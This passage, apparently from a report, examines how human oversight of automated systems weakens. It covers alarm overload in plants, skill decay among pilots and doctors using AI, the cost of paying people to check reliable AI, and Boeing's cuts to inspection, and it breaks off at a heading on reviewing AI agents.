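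The steady-running target of one alarm every ten minutes is based on an operator needing about ten minutes to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the reading recover. Much of that time is spent waiting for the process to respond, so the operator can do other work. Meeting the target also requires very few false alarms. A console that checks 1,000 readings once a minute makes 10,000 checks in ten minutes, so a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would use up the whole allowance.

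These limits are reasonable starting points, but the experimental evidence for them is weak. VanCamp writes that they rest largely on the practical experience of the companies on the standards committees, and he calls for more research into what operators can handle. He works for Emerson, which sells control systems, and is a voting member of the ISA 18.2 committee, so he has no obvious reason to understate the evidence. The limits also come from large plants with central control rooms. The IChemE guidance advises other industries to adjust them, and a factory worker who monitors an inspection station while doing assembly might need a stricter limit.

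### Deciding which alarms to keep

Alarm rationalisation is a review of each alarm to decide whether the plant needs it and how it should work. The plant first writes its rules, including what counts as an alarm and how to set priorities. A team that includes operators and engineers then asks, for each alarm, what the operator should do, how much time there is to do it, and what happens if nobody responds. If the team can't name a response, the signal shouldn't be an alarm. HSE says every alarm should have a defined response and sound early enough for the operator to carry it out.

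The answers also determine an alarm's priority. An alarm that gives the operator two minutes to prevent a fire should rank above one that gives an hour to prevent a spoiled batch. VanCamp warns against basing priority on the worst imaginable chain of events, in which the operator fails, the automatic protection fails and someone then makes another mistake. Almost any alarm could be rated critical on that basis.

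Reviewing every alarm takes a lot of work, so the IChemE guidance suggests that existing plants usually start with the few that sound most often. Suppose an operator gets 60 alarms an hour, 48 of them from ten faulty or badly adjusted sources, and three of the other 12 need action. Fixing those sources would cut the rate to 12 an hour and raise the share that need action from 5% to 25%. Unlike raising every alarm threshold, this wouldn't make the system miss more faults, provided the ten sources never give a useful warning. If most alarms have the wrong priority, the guidance recommends a full review, because changing them one at a time can make matters worse.

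The team can estimate how many alarms the new settings would eliminate by checking which alarms in the past month's or year's log would still have sounded. This doesn't show whether operators would respond better to the remaining alarms. Neither the IChemE guidance nor VanCamp reports alarm rates from a named plant before and after rationalisation. Some support comes from medicine. In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* (2018), 15 care providers used monitors with default alarm limits and 15 used monitors with limits adjusted to the patient's condition. The adjusted monitors produced fewer alarms, and the care providers using them responded at a higher rate.

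*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct test in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The study recruited 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, and analysed data from 87. One group had the original alarms and another had a system that filtered out non-critical ones. In the hardest scenario, an alarm flood, participants had to keep a reactor from overheating for 18 minutes. Their estimated chance of success in one statistical model was 22% with the original alarms and 52% with the filtered ones. In a second model, the figures were 31% and 38%.

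Depending on the model, rationalisation looks either very valuable or only slightly useful. The second model appears to treat the four groups as steps on a single scale, which forces its estimates towards a steady improvement from one group to the next. The first doesn't have that restriction and probably describes this comparison better. A direct test of the error rates also favoured the filtered alarms (p = 0.034). But each group had only about 22 people, and filtering made no significant difference to errors in the two easier scenarios.

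Two other groups had filtered alarms and on-screen procedures, and one also had an AI system that warned of faults early and suggested steps to fix them. The AI helped people recover faster in the easier scenarios but did not significantly improve their success during the flood. Amazu and colleagues caution against relying too heavily on such a system in complex emergencies.

### Predicting when an operator will fail

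Amazu and colleagues also tried to predict which participants would fail, using data that a plant's control system can record without cameras or sensors on the operator. Their better model was right 89.5% of the time and identified about 78% of failures. The number of alarms and the scenario helped most in predicting failure. The number of alarms a person acknowledged and the number of process displays they opened helped a little, but the time they took to start responding did not improve the predictions.

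The model's 89.5% accuracy is less impressive when compared with simple rules. Always predicting success would be right about 72% of the time, because participants succeeded in about that share of cases. Predicting failure in every flood and success everywhere else would be right about 82% of the time, judging by the success rates in each scenario. Much of the model's accuracy therefore comes from the difference in difficulty between scenarios, and emergencies in a real control room aren't labelled in advance.

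The model's warning might also come too late. The researchers counted alarms and actions over a whole scenario, and an operator's mistakes can set off more alarms, so a high count may partly reflect a failure that has already begun. To be useful, a system would need to predict failure from the first few minutes of data, early enough for a colleague to step in. Amazu and colleagues note that plants already log operators' actions but rarely analyse the records, so a sensible next step would be to test this with experienced crews.

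Even a well-designed alarm works only if someone notices it, finds the cause, chooses the right response and carries it out in time. If an operator succeeds at each step 95% of the time, and the steps are independent, the whole response succeeds about 81% of the time. After Milford Haven, HSE recommended making safety-critical alarms easy to distinguish and limiting alarms to the number that an operator can monitor. According to Human Factors 101, it also recommended that a plant's ultimate safety should not depend on an operator's response to an alarm.

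## How unaided skill declines when the machine does the work

An operator who notices an alarm and believes it still has to know what to do. A slow or wrong response may mean that the operator doesn't know what the process is currently doing, for example because a colleague switched off a pump an hour ago. Or the operator may know this but defer to the machine's diagnosis. A third possibility is that the operator can no longer work out the answer, even with the right readings and no machine to defer to. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, treat these as separate problems. Only the third is skill decay, the loss of an acquired skill through lack of practice.

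A plant can use a test to partly distinguish lost skill from deference to the machine and from not having followed the process. The test withholds the machine's advice and gives the operator time to catch up by studying the readings. If the operator still does worse than on the same test a year earlier, lost skill is a likely reason, and a briefing at the start of a shift would not fix it.

### How quickly people forget

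In 1998, Arthur and colleagues published a meta-analysis of how much skill people lose without practice. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) reproduces the results and also repeats the analysis using only studies from 1998 or earlier that tested skills involving movement, such as operating equipment.

The table gives the change in standard deviations. A value of −1 means that after the break, the average person performed about as well as someone at the 16th percentile had before it.

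| Time without practice | Arthur and colleagues | Results | Tatel, accuracy only | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to a week | −1.01 | 89 | −0.13 | 91 |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 | 13 | −0.75 | 9 |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 | 19 | −0.66 | 14 |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 | 33 | −0.71 | 67 |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 | 7 | −0.18 | 2 |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 | 11 | −1.12 | 6 |
| Over a year | −1.27 | 3 | −2.51 | 7 |

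The first row leaves out three results from Arthur and colleagues for breaks of less than a day, which showed no loss.

Both analyses found large losses after six months, but the loss in the 1998 figures doesn't grow steadily. People lost as much after a week as after six months to a year, probably because the rows combine different tasks and people, so a row with harder tasks will show a bigger loss. Only 14 of the 1998 results came from breaks longer than six months. Tatel's figures show a clearer trend, though the very large loss after a year is based on seven results.

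Tatel then added newer studies, and the published version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covers 457 reports. On average, people lost 0.08 standard deviations of accuracy and 0.06 of speed a month. They had lost half their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half their gains in speed after about 13 months. A manager who only times people's work could therefore miss much of the decline. Skill loss also varies a lot around these averages. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of research relevant to workplaces, found a moderate average loss of 0.38 standard deviations but no clear linear relationship between the loss and the length of the break.

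According to Gan and Gan's summary of the 1998 meta-analysis, people lose cognitive skills and accuracy faster than physical skills. This puts overseers at particular risk, because their job is mostly to work out what has gone wrong. Tatel left out tasks with no physical component, so Tatel's monthly rates may understate how fast people lose the ability to diagnose faults.

Rigg, Gray and colleagues (1982) mention chemical operators, astronauts and Army riflemen as people whose procedural skills decline without practice, and say that for many tasks this happens within a few weeks. This is thin evidence about plants, since they don't report how much skill the operators lost or whether automation was the reason. The more detailed evidence below comes from cockpits, hospitals and an accounting team.

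Overseers also differ from most people in experiments on forgetting, who learn a task and then stop doing it completely. An overseer may have done the job by hand for years and still watches the machine do it every day. Long experience should slow the decline. Watching might also help, but only if the overseer follows what the machine does.

### What pilots keep and what they lose

Airline pilots supervise an autopilot that does most of the flying. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged about 17,800 hours of flying experience. All had learned to navigate by radio beacon, but none still practised it.

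The pilots' hand-flying was mostly sound. Only two of them ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot how to steer) switched off. Yet when the pilots flew an arrival this way, they went off course on only one of 48 course assignments. They missed 15% of their speed targets, compared with 8% on autopilot, a difference that was not statistically significant.

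Navigation without the flight computer went much worse, and only one pilot completed it without a significant error. Fifteen of the 16 could still use the equipment to tune a radio beacon and fly to it, but the pilots had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Four never set the final approach course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing.

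The researchers also secretly switched off the system that warns of instrument failures and introduced three faults. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots took each step.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Identified the fault | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow altimeter | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| Wrong heading | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
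| False airspeed | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 triggered the stall warning |

Almost every pilot noticed each fault, but many were slow to diagnose it or failed to correct it. When the airspeed reading was false, half of the pilots triggered the stall warning at least four times. A test that measured only whether pilots noticed a fault would have shown almost no problems. Pilots who said they sometimes practised handling puzzling instrument readings did no better, perhaps because airlines have them rehearse only a few familiar failures.

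Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues think pilots who stop following the flight when the automation is on gradually lose the ability to do the thinking themselves. But these pilots may have just been less attentive that day. The researchers also tested each pilot only once, so they can't show that anyone's skill had declined.

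Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 study in which Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots kept most of their hand-eye skill, but their cognitive skills, including their memory for procedures, had declined significantly. Even hand-flying needs some practice, though. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent practice predicted the quality of a manual approach better than total flying experience did.

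Bainbridge expected that operators who had spent years watching a screen would control a plant like beginners. This is consistent with the pilots' steady hand-flying, because controlling a chemical process by hand is more like navigating than steering. An operator who opens a valve may have to wait many minutes for the temperature to respond, and needs to predict where it will settle.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

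Looking for growths during a colonoscopy is much like visual inspection in a factory. AI systems can mark possible adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer, on the video during the examination. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported that after four Polish centres introduced such a system, doctors working without it found at least one adenoma in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before.

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reports that the centres in the study introduced the AI in late 2021 and then used it on some dates but not others. The researchers compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before its introduction with 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors averaged 28 years' experience. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after the AI was introduced (95% confidence interval 11%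 to 47%). If adenomas were equally common in both periods, doctors missed about a fifth of the patients whose adenomas they would previously have found.

This was an observational study, so something other than AI could have caused the fall. Zhou points out that it's unclear how the researchers selected the later patients, and that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking. The two periods also fell in different seasons. The result is more convincing because the later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas. But doctors still found the same average number of advanced adenomas per examination, and those matter most.

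Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. They were highly experienced and kept examining some patients without AI, so it would be surprising if they had forgotten so much in three months. They may instead have searched less actively. Zhou cites an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the video when they used AI. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the Polish study, suspects over-reliance was part of the cause, according to Rogelberg (2025) in Fortune.

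A Norwegian trial found no lasting decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

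| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly from before the AI was introduced to after it was removed. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval ranges from a fall to about 23% to a rise to about 31%, so a sizeable decline is still possible. These doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, which may mean they never relied on it much.

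The Polish study also tested doctors while they were still using AI with other patients, whereas the Norwegian study tested them after the AI had been removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the AI is gone. This fits a change in how hard doctors search better than a loss of skill, but doctors could also have lost skill and relearned it. Most of the Norwegian doctors did dozens of unaided examinations after the removal, so an average over all those examinations could hide a poor first week, a problem Tatel warns about in research on forgetting. This matters in a factory because an inspector whose AI fails has to catch defects immediately, before there is time to relearn.

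*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, compared 4,712 matched patients over three years at a Japanese hospital where half of the examination rooms had AI. Doctors' detection rates in the rooms without AI did not decline, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, calls this reassuring but notes that the study involved a single hospital and that developers of the AI were on the research team.

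*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a later letter about the same data, points out that doctors without AI found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate of doctors with it. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with tiny growths. If so, the AI does harm while it is running, and testing doctors without it would not reveal the problem.

The Polish result is therefore a good reason to measure unaided performance, but it isn't good evidence that experienced people lose their skill within three months.

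### Losses that nobody measured

If doctors or inspectors lose skill, their employers may not find out as long as the machine keeps working. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) followed the first year of an AI system that plans radiation treatment for cancer. The system proposes how to deliver enough radiation to a tumour while sparing healthy tissue around it, and staff review and adjust the plan. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops and observed 52 work sessions.

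The system succeeded by the hospital's usual measures, making planning 15% faster and the plans slightly better. But staff had begun to work differently. One planner who used to prepare three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's. A physicist said the AI's suggestions had all started to look right, even when they weren't perfect. Nobody recorded any harm from this, and one administrator asked what the problem was if everything looked good.

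The complaints became more concrete after about six months, and by the ninth month at least three planners said they had become slower or less proficient at planning by hand. The early changes could explain this, since people who make fewer plans by hand get less practice, and as they slow down they have more reason to accept the AI's plan. But some experienced doctors ignored the AI on unusual cases, and one participant made a plan without it every week to stay in practice.

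This evidence is almost entirely qualitative. During a workshop, the researchers asked a couple of planners to make a plan without AI, and it took them longer than it used to. But the paper gives no times from before the AI arrived and has no comparison group. Elsewhere, it identifies one of the people quoted about this exercise as a physicist. Partway through the year, the researchers also added a feature showing who had made earlier decisions and why, which may have changed how staff used the system. The study gives a believable account of how a habit can lead to a loss of skill, but it can't show how much skill anyone lost.

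In *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) found a similar loss at an IT services firm that used software to account for fixed assets, such as buildings and computers that a company owns for years. Managers discontinued the software even though it seemed to work well. The accountants discovered only then that they couldn't do the task without it, which caused major problems for clients, according to iTnews' *AI and skillsets*.

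*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) explains the loss as a set of feedback loops. As the accountants relied more on the software, both they and the firm became complacent. They paid less attention to what the software was doing, checked its results less carefully, and did less to keep up their own knowledge. This eroded the accountants' skill, and neither they nor their managers necessarily noticed.

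Rinta-Kahila (2024) writes that after the failure, the accounting manager still thought the software was highly beneficial and said the team was caught off guard because of complacency. The manager could be right about both. The software may have saved more than the failure cost, but the firm couldn't weigh the two because it didn't know it was losing the skill. Gan and Gan argue that even a firm that foresees the loss may choose to accept it.

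This is a single case, reconstructed afterward, so we can't tell from it how common such losses are or how long they take. But it shows that a whole team can lose the ability to do a task while the firm assumes they can still do it. A factory that plans to return to manual inspection if its AI fails makes the same kind of assumption, unless it has recently tried inspecting manually.

### People who never learned the task

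Workers who start after the machine arrives may have no unaided skill to lose. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) warns that people who use AI agents for a task may never develop the basic skills they need to become experts in it. This position paper does not test the claim, but some experiments are relevant to it.

In 2026, Shen and Tamkin published an experiment on people learning to use a programming library, a collection of ready-made code. Gan and Gan report that AI assistance could affect how well people learned, depending on how they used it. Someone who asks an AI to explain an error may learn more than someone who asks it to write the whole program. The experiment studied learning, so it doesn't show what happens to a skill over months of supervising a machine.

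The Norwegian trial followed less experienced doctors for longer. They found more polyps while they had AI, but once it was removed, they did about as well as they had before they got it, after adjusting for differences between patients. By then, the average doctor had been in the study for well over a year, so you might expect some improvement from experience alone. But the trial had no group that trained without AI, so it can't show whether the AI held them back. The doctors had also done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began, so they weren't complete beginners.

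Newcomers may also find it harder to tell when they need to take over. In the cancer-care study, experienced staff seemed to know when to distrust the system, while less experienced staff sometimes felt too secure even with complex cases. The 16 pilots had all trained thoroughly in manual flying before they came to rely on automation, and Casner and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold if airlines cut back on that training.

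A factory can get worse at inspecting parts without AI even if none of its inspectors do. For example, a factory might have ten inspectors who each catch 90% of defects without AI. Every year, two of them leave and are replaced by people who have only ever worked with AI and catch 70% without it. If everyone who leaves is from the original ten, the average falls to 78% after three years. A factory that tested only its long-serving inspectors would find no decline. Refresher training wouldn't be enough for the newcomers, because they would be learning to inspect without AI for the first time.

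## Why organisations invest less in human checking as machines improve

A factory whose inspectors are losing their skill at checking parts without the machine can pay for more practice and training. But practice takes time away from production, and it seems to bring less benefit as the machine improves. Each inspector makes a similar choice when deciding how closely to check a part that is almost certainly fine. Oversight can therefore weaken even when everyone makes sensible trade-offs.

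### Less effort with a better AI

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) tested whether people try less when they have a better AI. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform and paid them their usual hourly rates plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter read 44 job applications and decided which applicants were good enough at maths to interview. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had measured people's maths skills, so every decision had a right answer.

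Some recruiters worked without AI. The others had an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or 99% of the time, and they knew its accuracy. All the recruiters practised on 12 applications with feedback, then judged 32 without feedback. The table covers those 32 applications for the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check. Each figure for recruiters with an AI is the average for those without one plus the estimated effect of that AI.

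| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | 99% AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| Score weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |

There is good evidence that people make less effort when their AI is better. Recruiters whose AI was 75% accurate spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those whose AI was 85% accurate, and they followed its advice less often. Within the hour, the group with the less accurate AI became less careful too. They spent about 12 seconds longer than recruiters with no AI on each of the first 16 applications, but only 8 seconds longer on each of the last 16.

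The evidence that lower effort led to worse decisions is much weaker. The share of correct decisions differed by one percentage point between the 75% and 85% groups, which could easily be chance (p = 0.5). The difference in the confidence-weighted score was borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the statistical model).

Recruiters with the 85% AI were right only 74% of the time, so they would also have done much better by accepting all of its advice. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, asks whether it is better for the human to be asleep at the wheel, and in this experiment it would have been. In Dell'Acqua's results, recruiters with the high-quality AI did slightly but not significantly better than those with none, although a popular book that Collins quotes says they made worse decisions.

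A simple version of Dell'Acqua's theory shows how a better AI could lead to worse decisions. Suppose a recruiter values a right answer five times as much as avoiding the effort of working it out. Checking the AI is then worthwhile only if it has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. The recruiter will check everything from the AI that is right 75% of the time and nothing from the one that is right 85% of the time. If checking always gives the right answer, the worse AI leads to perfect decisions and the better one to 85% accuracy. But the recruiters without AI were right only 72% of the time, so checking was far from perfect. A better AI is more likely to lead to worse decisions in jobs where people who try hard can reliably catch its mistakes.

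### The price of attention

An employer could try paying people to check carefully again. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argued in 2025 that this becomes more expensive as AI improves, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. As Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises their argument, the pay needed to keep people checking rises sharply because they have to spend effort reviewing output that is almost always correct.

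Suppose an AI's verdict is wrong on a share $p$ of parts. A careful check costs an inspector $k$ in time and effort and catches a wrong verdict with probability $q$. The manager can't see whether the inspector really looked, so the factory pays a bonus $b$ for each error caught. Checking is worthwhile for the inspector only if the expected bonus covers the effort:

$$pqb \geq k, \quad \text{so} \quad b \geq \frac{k}{pq}$$

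The table assumes that a check costs the inspector 50 cents and catches 90% of errors. The last column shows what happens if the factory instead pays the same bonus for every part that ends up with the right verdict.

| AI's error rate | Smallest bonus that works | Average cost per part, paying for caught errors | Average cost per part, paying for correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $5.56 | $0.50 | $5.50 |
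| 1 in 100 | $55.56 | $0.50 | $55.50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $555.56 | $0.50 | $555.50 |

Paying inspectors for correct verdicts becomes very expensive as the AI improves, because the factory is mostly paying them for the AI's work. Paying only for caught errors costs the same on average however good the AI is. But with an error rate of 1 in 1,000, an inspector would earn a $556 bonus only about once every 1,100 parts. Most people would want higher pay to accept such irregular income, and some would probably stop checking long before the next bonus.

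*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a more general result. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs, the cost of keeping people checking grows at least as fast as $1/p$, where $p$ is the error rate. Under more complicated rules based only on whether outputs are correct, the cost still grows without limit, but perhaps only as fast as $\log(1/p)$. When errors fall from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000, $1/p$ grows a hundredfold and $\log(1/p)$ only threefold, so a better pay scheme might avoid most of the increase. The proofs assume that pay can't be negative, which rules out large fines for missed errors.

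Yin and colleagues suggest planting errors and paying inspectors a bonus for each one they catch. If the factory planted errors in 2% of parts, a bonus of about $28 would be enough, however rarely the AI failed on its own, and an inspector would earn one roughly every 56 parts. The researchers tested the idea with simulated workers whose effort followed an assumed formula, so the results don't show how real inspectors would respond.

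Experiments with people suggest that incentives matter but have side effects. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that bonuses that varied with the situation improved the joint performance of people and AI. The bonuses also increased mental workload, and people completed fewer tasks.

If paying people to stay attentive costs too much, a firm may sensibly choose one of three alternatives listed by Wharton: delaying the better AI, using it without oversight and accepting some failures, or using a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. A firm could also keep an inspector at the station without paying enough to keep them attentive.

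### Investing in skill

The contracting argument assumes that the inspector could catch the error if they tried. Gan and Gan model an organisation's earlier decision about how much checking skill to maintain. In their model, staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker that is sometimes out of service.

Each source of evidence adds to the square of the staff's sensitivity, $d'$. People without special training contribute 0.25, trained skill contributes $K$, and the checker contributes $G$, which is zero when it is out of service. If staff wrongly flag 5% of sound items, their hit rate $H$ satisfies

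$$z(H) = \sqrt{0.25 + K + G} - 1.645$$

Suppose the organisation is considering raising skill $K$ from 2 to 3. With a weak checker ($G = 2.25$), the extra skill raises detection from 68% to 76%. With a strong one ($G = 16$), it raises detection only from 99.6% to 99.7%, which is hardly worth paying for. If the checker is out of service, it raises detection from 44% to 56%. A better checker therefore removes most of the everyday benefit of extra skill without reducing its benefit in an outage.

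The staff lose 15% of their skill each period. The organisation can replace it through training, or by having people do some routine work by hand, which is slower. It chooses the mix that minimises the cost of maintaining skill plus the expected harm from missed errors. When the checker improves, the last units of skill prevent less expected harm than they cost to maintain, so the organisation stops maintaining them. In the illustration, a small amount of training is cheaper than practice, so the organisation drops routine practice first.

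The table shows the results after the checker has worked for a long time and then fails.

| | Weak checker | Intermediate | Strong checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Skill, $K$ | 5.12 | 2.46 | 0.48 |
| Detection while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Detection when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| After 5 periods without it | 77.1% | 69.7% | 62.6% |
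| After 10 periods without it | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the strong checker has almost no fallback when the checker first fails, since people with no special training would catch about 13% of errors. It starts rebuilding immediately and nearly catches up after ten periods. The organisation in this model is not careless, since it foresees the loss of skill and bears the full cost of every missed error. If the organisation with the intermediate checker bore only 30% of that cost, it would detect 23% of errors at the start of an outage, instead of 50%.

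These figures come from a simulation whose parameters Gan and Gan chose for illustration. The 21.5% is a worst case, because it follows a long spell without failures. Averaged over all simulated outages, the organisation with the strong checker detects about 28% of errors in the first period.

### Why retraining comes too late

A manager might plan to retrain people once the checker fails, but they would still have to manage until the training took effect. Gan and Gan give a separate example in which the organisation needs 1 unit of skill, loses 10% each period, and gets no benefit from new training until four periods after the failure. Starting with exactly 1 unit, it would have 0.9, 0.81 and then 0.729 in the next three periods. To have enough throughout, it must start with

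$$\frac{1}{0.9^3} \approx 1.372$$

So it needs 37% more skill than the task requires. The size of this reserve depends heavily on how fast people forget. If they lost only 1% of their skill each period, 3% extra would be enough. A 10% loss is roughly what Tatel's meta-analysis suggests for a month without practice, if people lose a constant share of their accuracy gains each month. An organisation can hold a smaller reserve if trainees are already due to finish training, if doing the work by hand during the outage keeps people in practice, or if the outage is short.

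### When the model fails

The claim that better checkers lead to less skill rests on several assumptions, although the reserve calculation doesn't depend on why skill falls. The most important assumption is that people and the checker provide separate evidence that can be added together. If skilled people benefit more from a good checker than unskilled people do, improving it could make skill more valuable. If people and the checker tend to miss the same errors, adding their evidence overstates what they can detect together.

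The result can also fail when limits on false alarms are very strict and the checker catches fewer than half of errors, because extra evidence then has increasing returns. Gan and Gan prove that this can't happen if the false-alarm rate is above about 2.3%, or if the checker catches at least half of errors with help only from untrained people.

The illustration also assumes that the checker is out of service 20% of the time, which would be a lot for a factory's inspection system. If outages were rarer, the firm would have even less reason to maintain skill, but it would also need that skill less often. The model assumes that staff know when the checker has failed, so it doesn't cover cases where the checker starts missing a new type of defect without anyone noticing.

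In *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026), human skill matters only when the AI fails. What reduces the need for a fallback in that model is a more reliable AI, and a more capable one doesn't by itself change how often the firm needs people. *The Institutional Window* (2026) uses the same approach to ask how much work people must do themselves to keep their skill constant. If people learn only from the AI's failures, the required share of cases is

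$$h = \frac{\gamma}{\varphi\pi + \gamma}$$

where $\pi$ is the AI's failure rate, $\varphi$ is how fast people learn from failures, and $\gamma$ is how fast their skill erodes. If $\varphi$ is ten times $\gamma$, people must work on half of all cases when the AI fails 10% of the time, and on 91% when it fails 1% of the time. A firm with a more reliable AI would therefore have to pay for more practice just when it has less reason to want it. People may also learn something from checking correct output, which would reduce the required share. But *The Institutional Window* shows that it would still rise with reliability unless a correct output taught them as much as a failure.

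### Boeing's quality inspectors

Boeing shows how a firm can cut checking for reasons that seem sensible at the time. Its aircraft assembly is mostly manual, so this is evidence about organisational pressure, not AI. Bend Bulletin's *Boeing overhauls quality controls* (2019) reports that the company planned to cut about 450 of its roughly 3,000 quality inspectors in the Seattle area in 2019, and possibly another 450 in 2020. Mechanics with new measuring tools would verify much of their own work, and for some jobs inspectors would check one part in every 100 or 1,000.

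Boeing's vice president of quality defended cutting inspections by saying that they were at best 87% effective and that mechanics had come to depend on a second person to check their work. According to an internal document, the cuts would also mean that mechanics no longer had to wait for an inspector. Boeing's figures also showed 20% fewer defects per aircraft in 2018 than in 2017.

The 87% figure is a weak argument for removing inspections. If mechanics make 100 mistakes and inspectors catch 87, 13 get through. Without inspectors, mechanics would have to make 87% fewer mistakes to match that, so a 20% reduction is far too small. The new tools may have prevented far more than 20% of mistakes on particular jobs, and later checks may have caught some of the rest, but Boeing would have needed to show this for each job.

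The falling defect count may also have been misleading. Gates reports in *Citing audit, Boeing quality inspectors question job cuts* that Boeing dropped checks where a process was "stable", meaning inspectors found few defects. Several inspectors said managers had pressed them to have defects fixed but not recorded. Federal investigators confirmed some unrecorded repairs, which Boeing's vice president called isolated cases. Even without such pressure, fewer inspections will find fewer defects, which can make a process look stable enough for further cuts.

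As a safeguard against this, Boeing's auditors watched a random sample of jobs, including 1,200 of the 60,000 electrical grounding jobs done over three months in late 2018. Mechanics did 93% of them correctly, short of the required 95%, so inspectors had to return to that work until ten aircraft in a row met the standard. Boeing reasonably said this showed that the system worked. But if the sample was representative, mechanics had done about 4,200 of the 60,000 jobs wrongly.

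*Boeing braces for battle—with its own union* (Tully, 2024) reports that, by the machinists' union's count, Boeing removed about 3,200 of 14,300 inspections per 737 Max between 2017 and 2019. The union took ten cases to the Federal Aviation Administration, which found in 2021 that Boeing had broken the rules in all of them. By early 2024, Boeing had about 3,600 inspectors, 20% more than its pre-pandemic peak. *Boeing expects more changes at supplier Spirit Aero as merger approaches* (Rosenblatt) reports that Boeing later worked with its supplier Spirit AeroSystems to add an inspection checkpoint at the end of the fuselage line.

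In January 2024, a panel blew off a 737 Max in flight because workers had not reinstalled four bolts. Boeing had no record of the work on the panel, and Tully found no evidence that anyone had told inspectors about it. More inspectors might not have helped if they didn't know there was a job to check, so the evidence doesn't show that the cuts caused the accident.

### When less human skill is the right choice

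A firm that lets human skill decline may still end up safer. In the long run, Gan and Gan's organisation with the strong checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weak checker. It misses more during outages, 41.3% compared with 23.0%, but its better performance the rest of the time outweighs this. Its total cost per period, including harm, is also lower, at 0.70 compared with 1.84 when both start with the same skill.

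Research on dividing work between people and AI supports a similar view. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. The best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones. Showing people the AI's predictions on the uncertain cases added almost no benefit. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Moehring describes a study in which radiologists did no better with an AI than without it, although the AI alone outperformed about three quarters of them. In settings like these, asking people to check everything can waste effort without improving safety. But if nobody checks the confident cases, the firm needs another way to notice when the AI is confidently wrong.

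Expected harm is also a good guide only if the firm counts all of it, and a factory may not pay the full cost of a defect that injures a customer. Gan and Gan also assume in their averages that errors are equally common whether or not the checker works. A change of supplier could break this assumption by introducing a new defect and confusing the checker at the same time.

A firm worried about this could keep the strong checker and require staff to be able to detect at least half of errors whenever it fails. In the model, this requirement raises the cost of using the strong checker by about 15%, to 0.81 per period, which is still less than half the cost of using the weak one. During an outage, staff could also flag more items on weaker evidence. Raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% would increase initial detection from 21.5% to 50.6% without extra training. A factory that can safely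 hold its parts until the checker is working again may need very little human checking in reserve.

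## How people's review of AI agents changes with use

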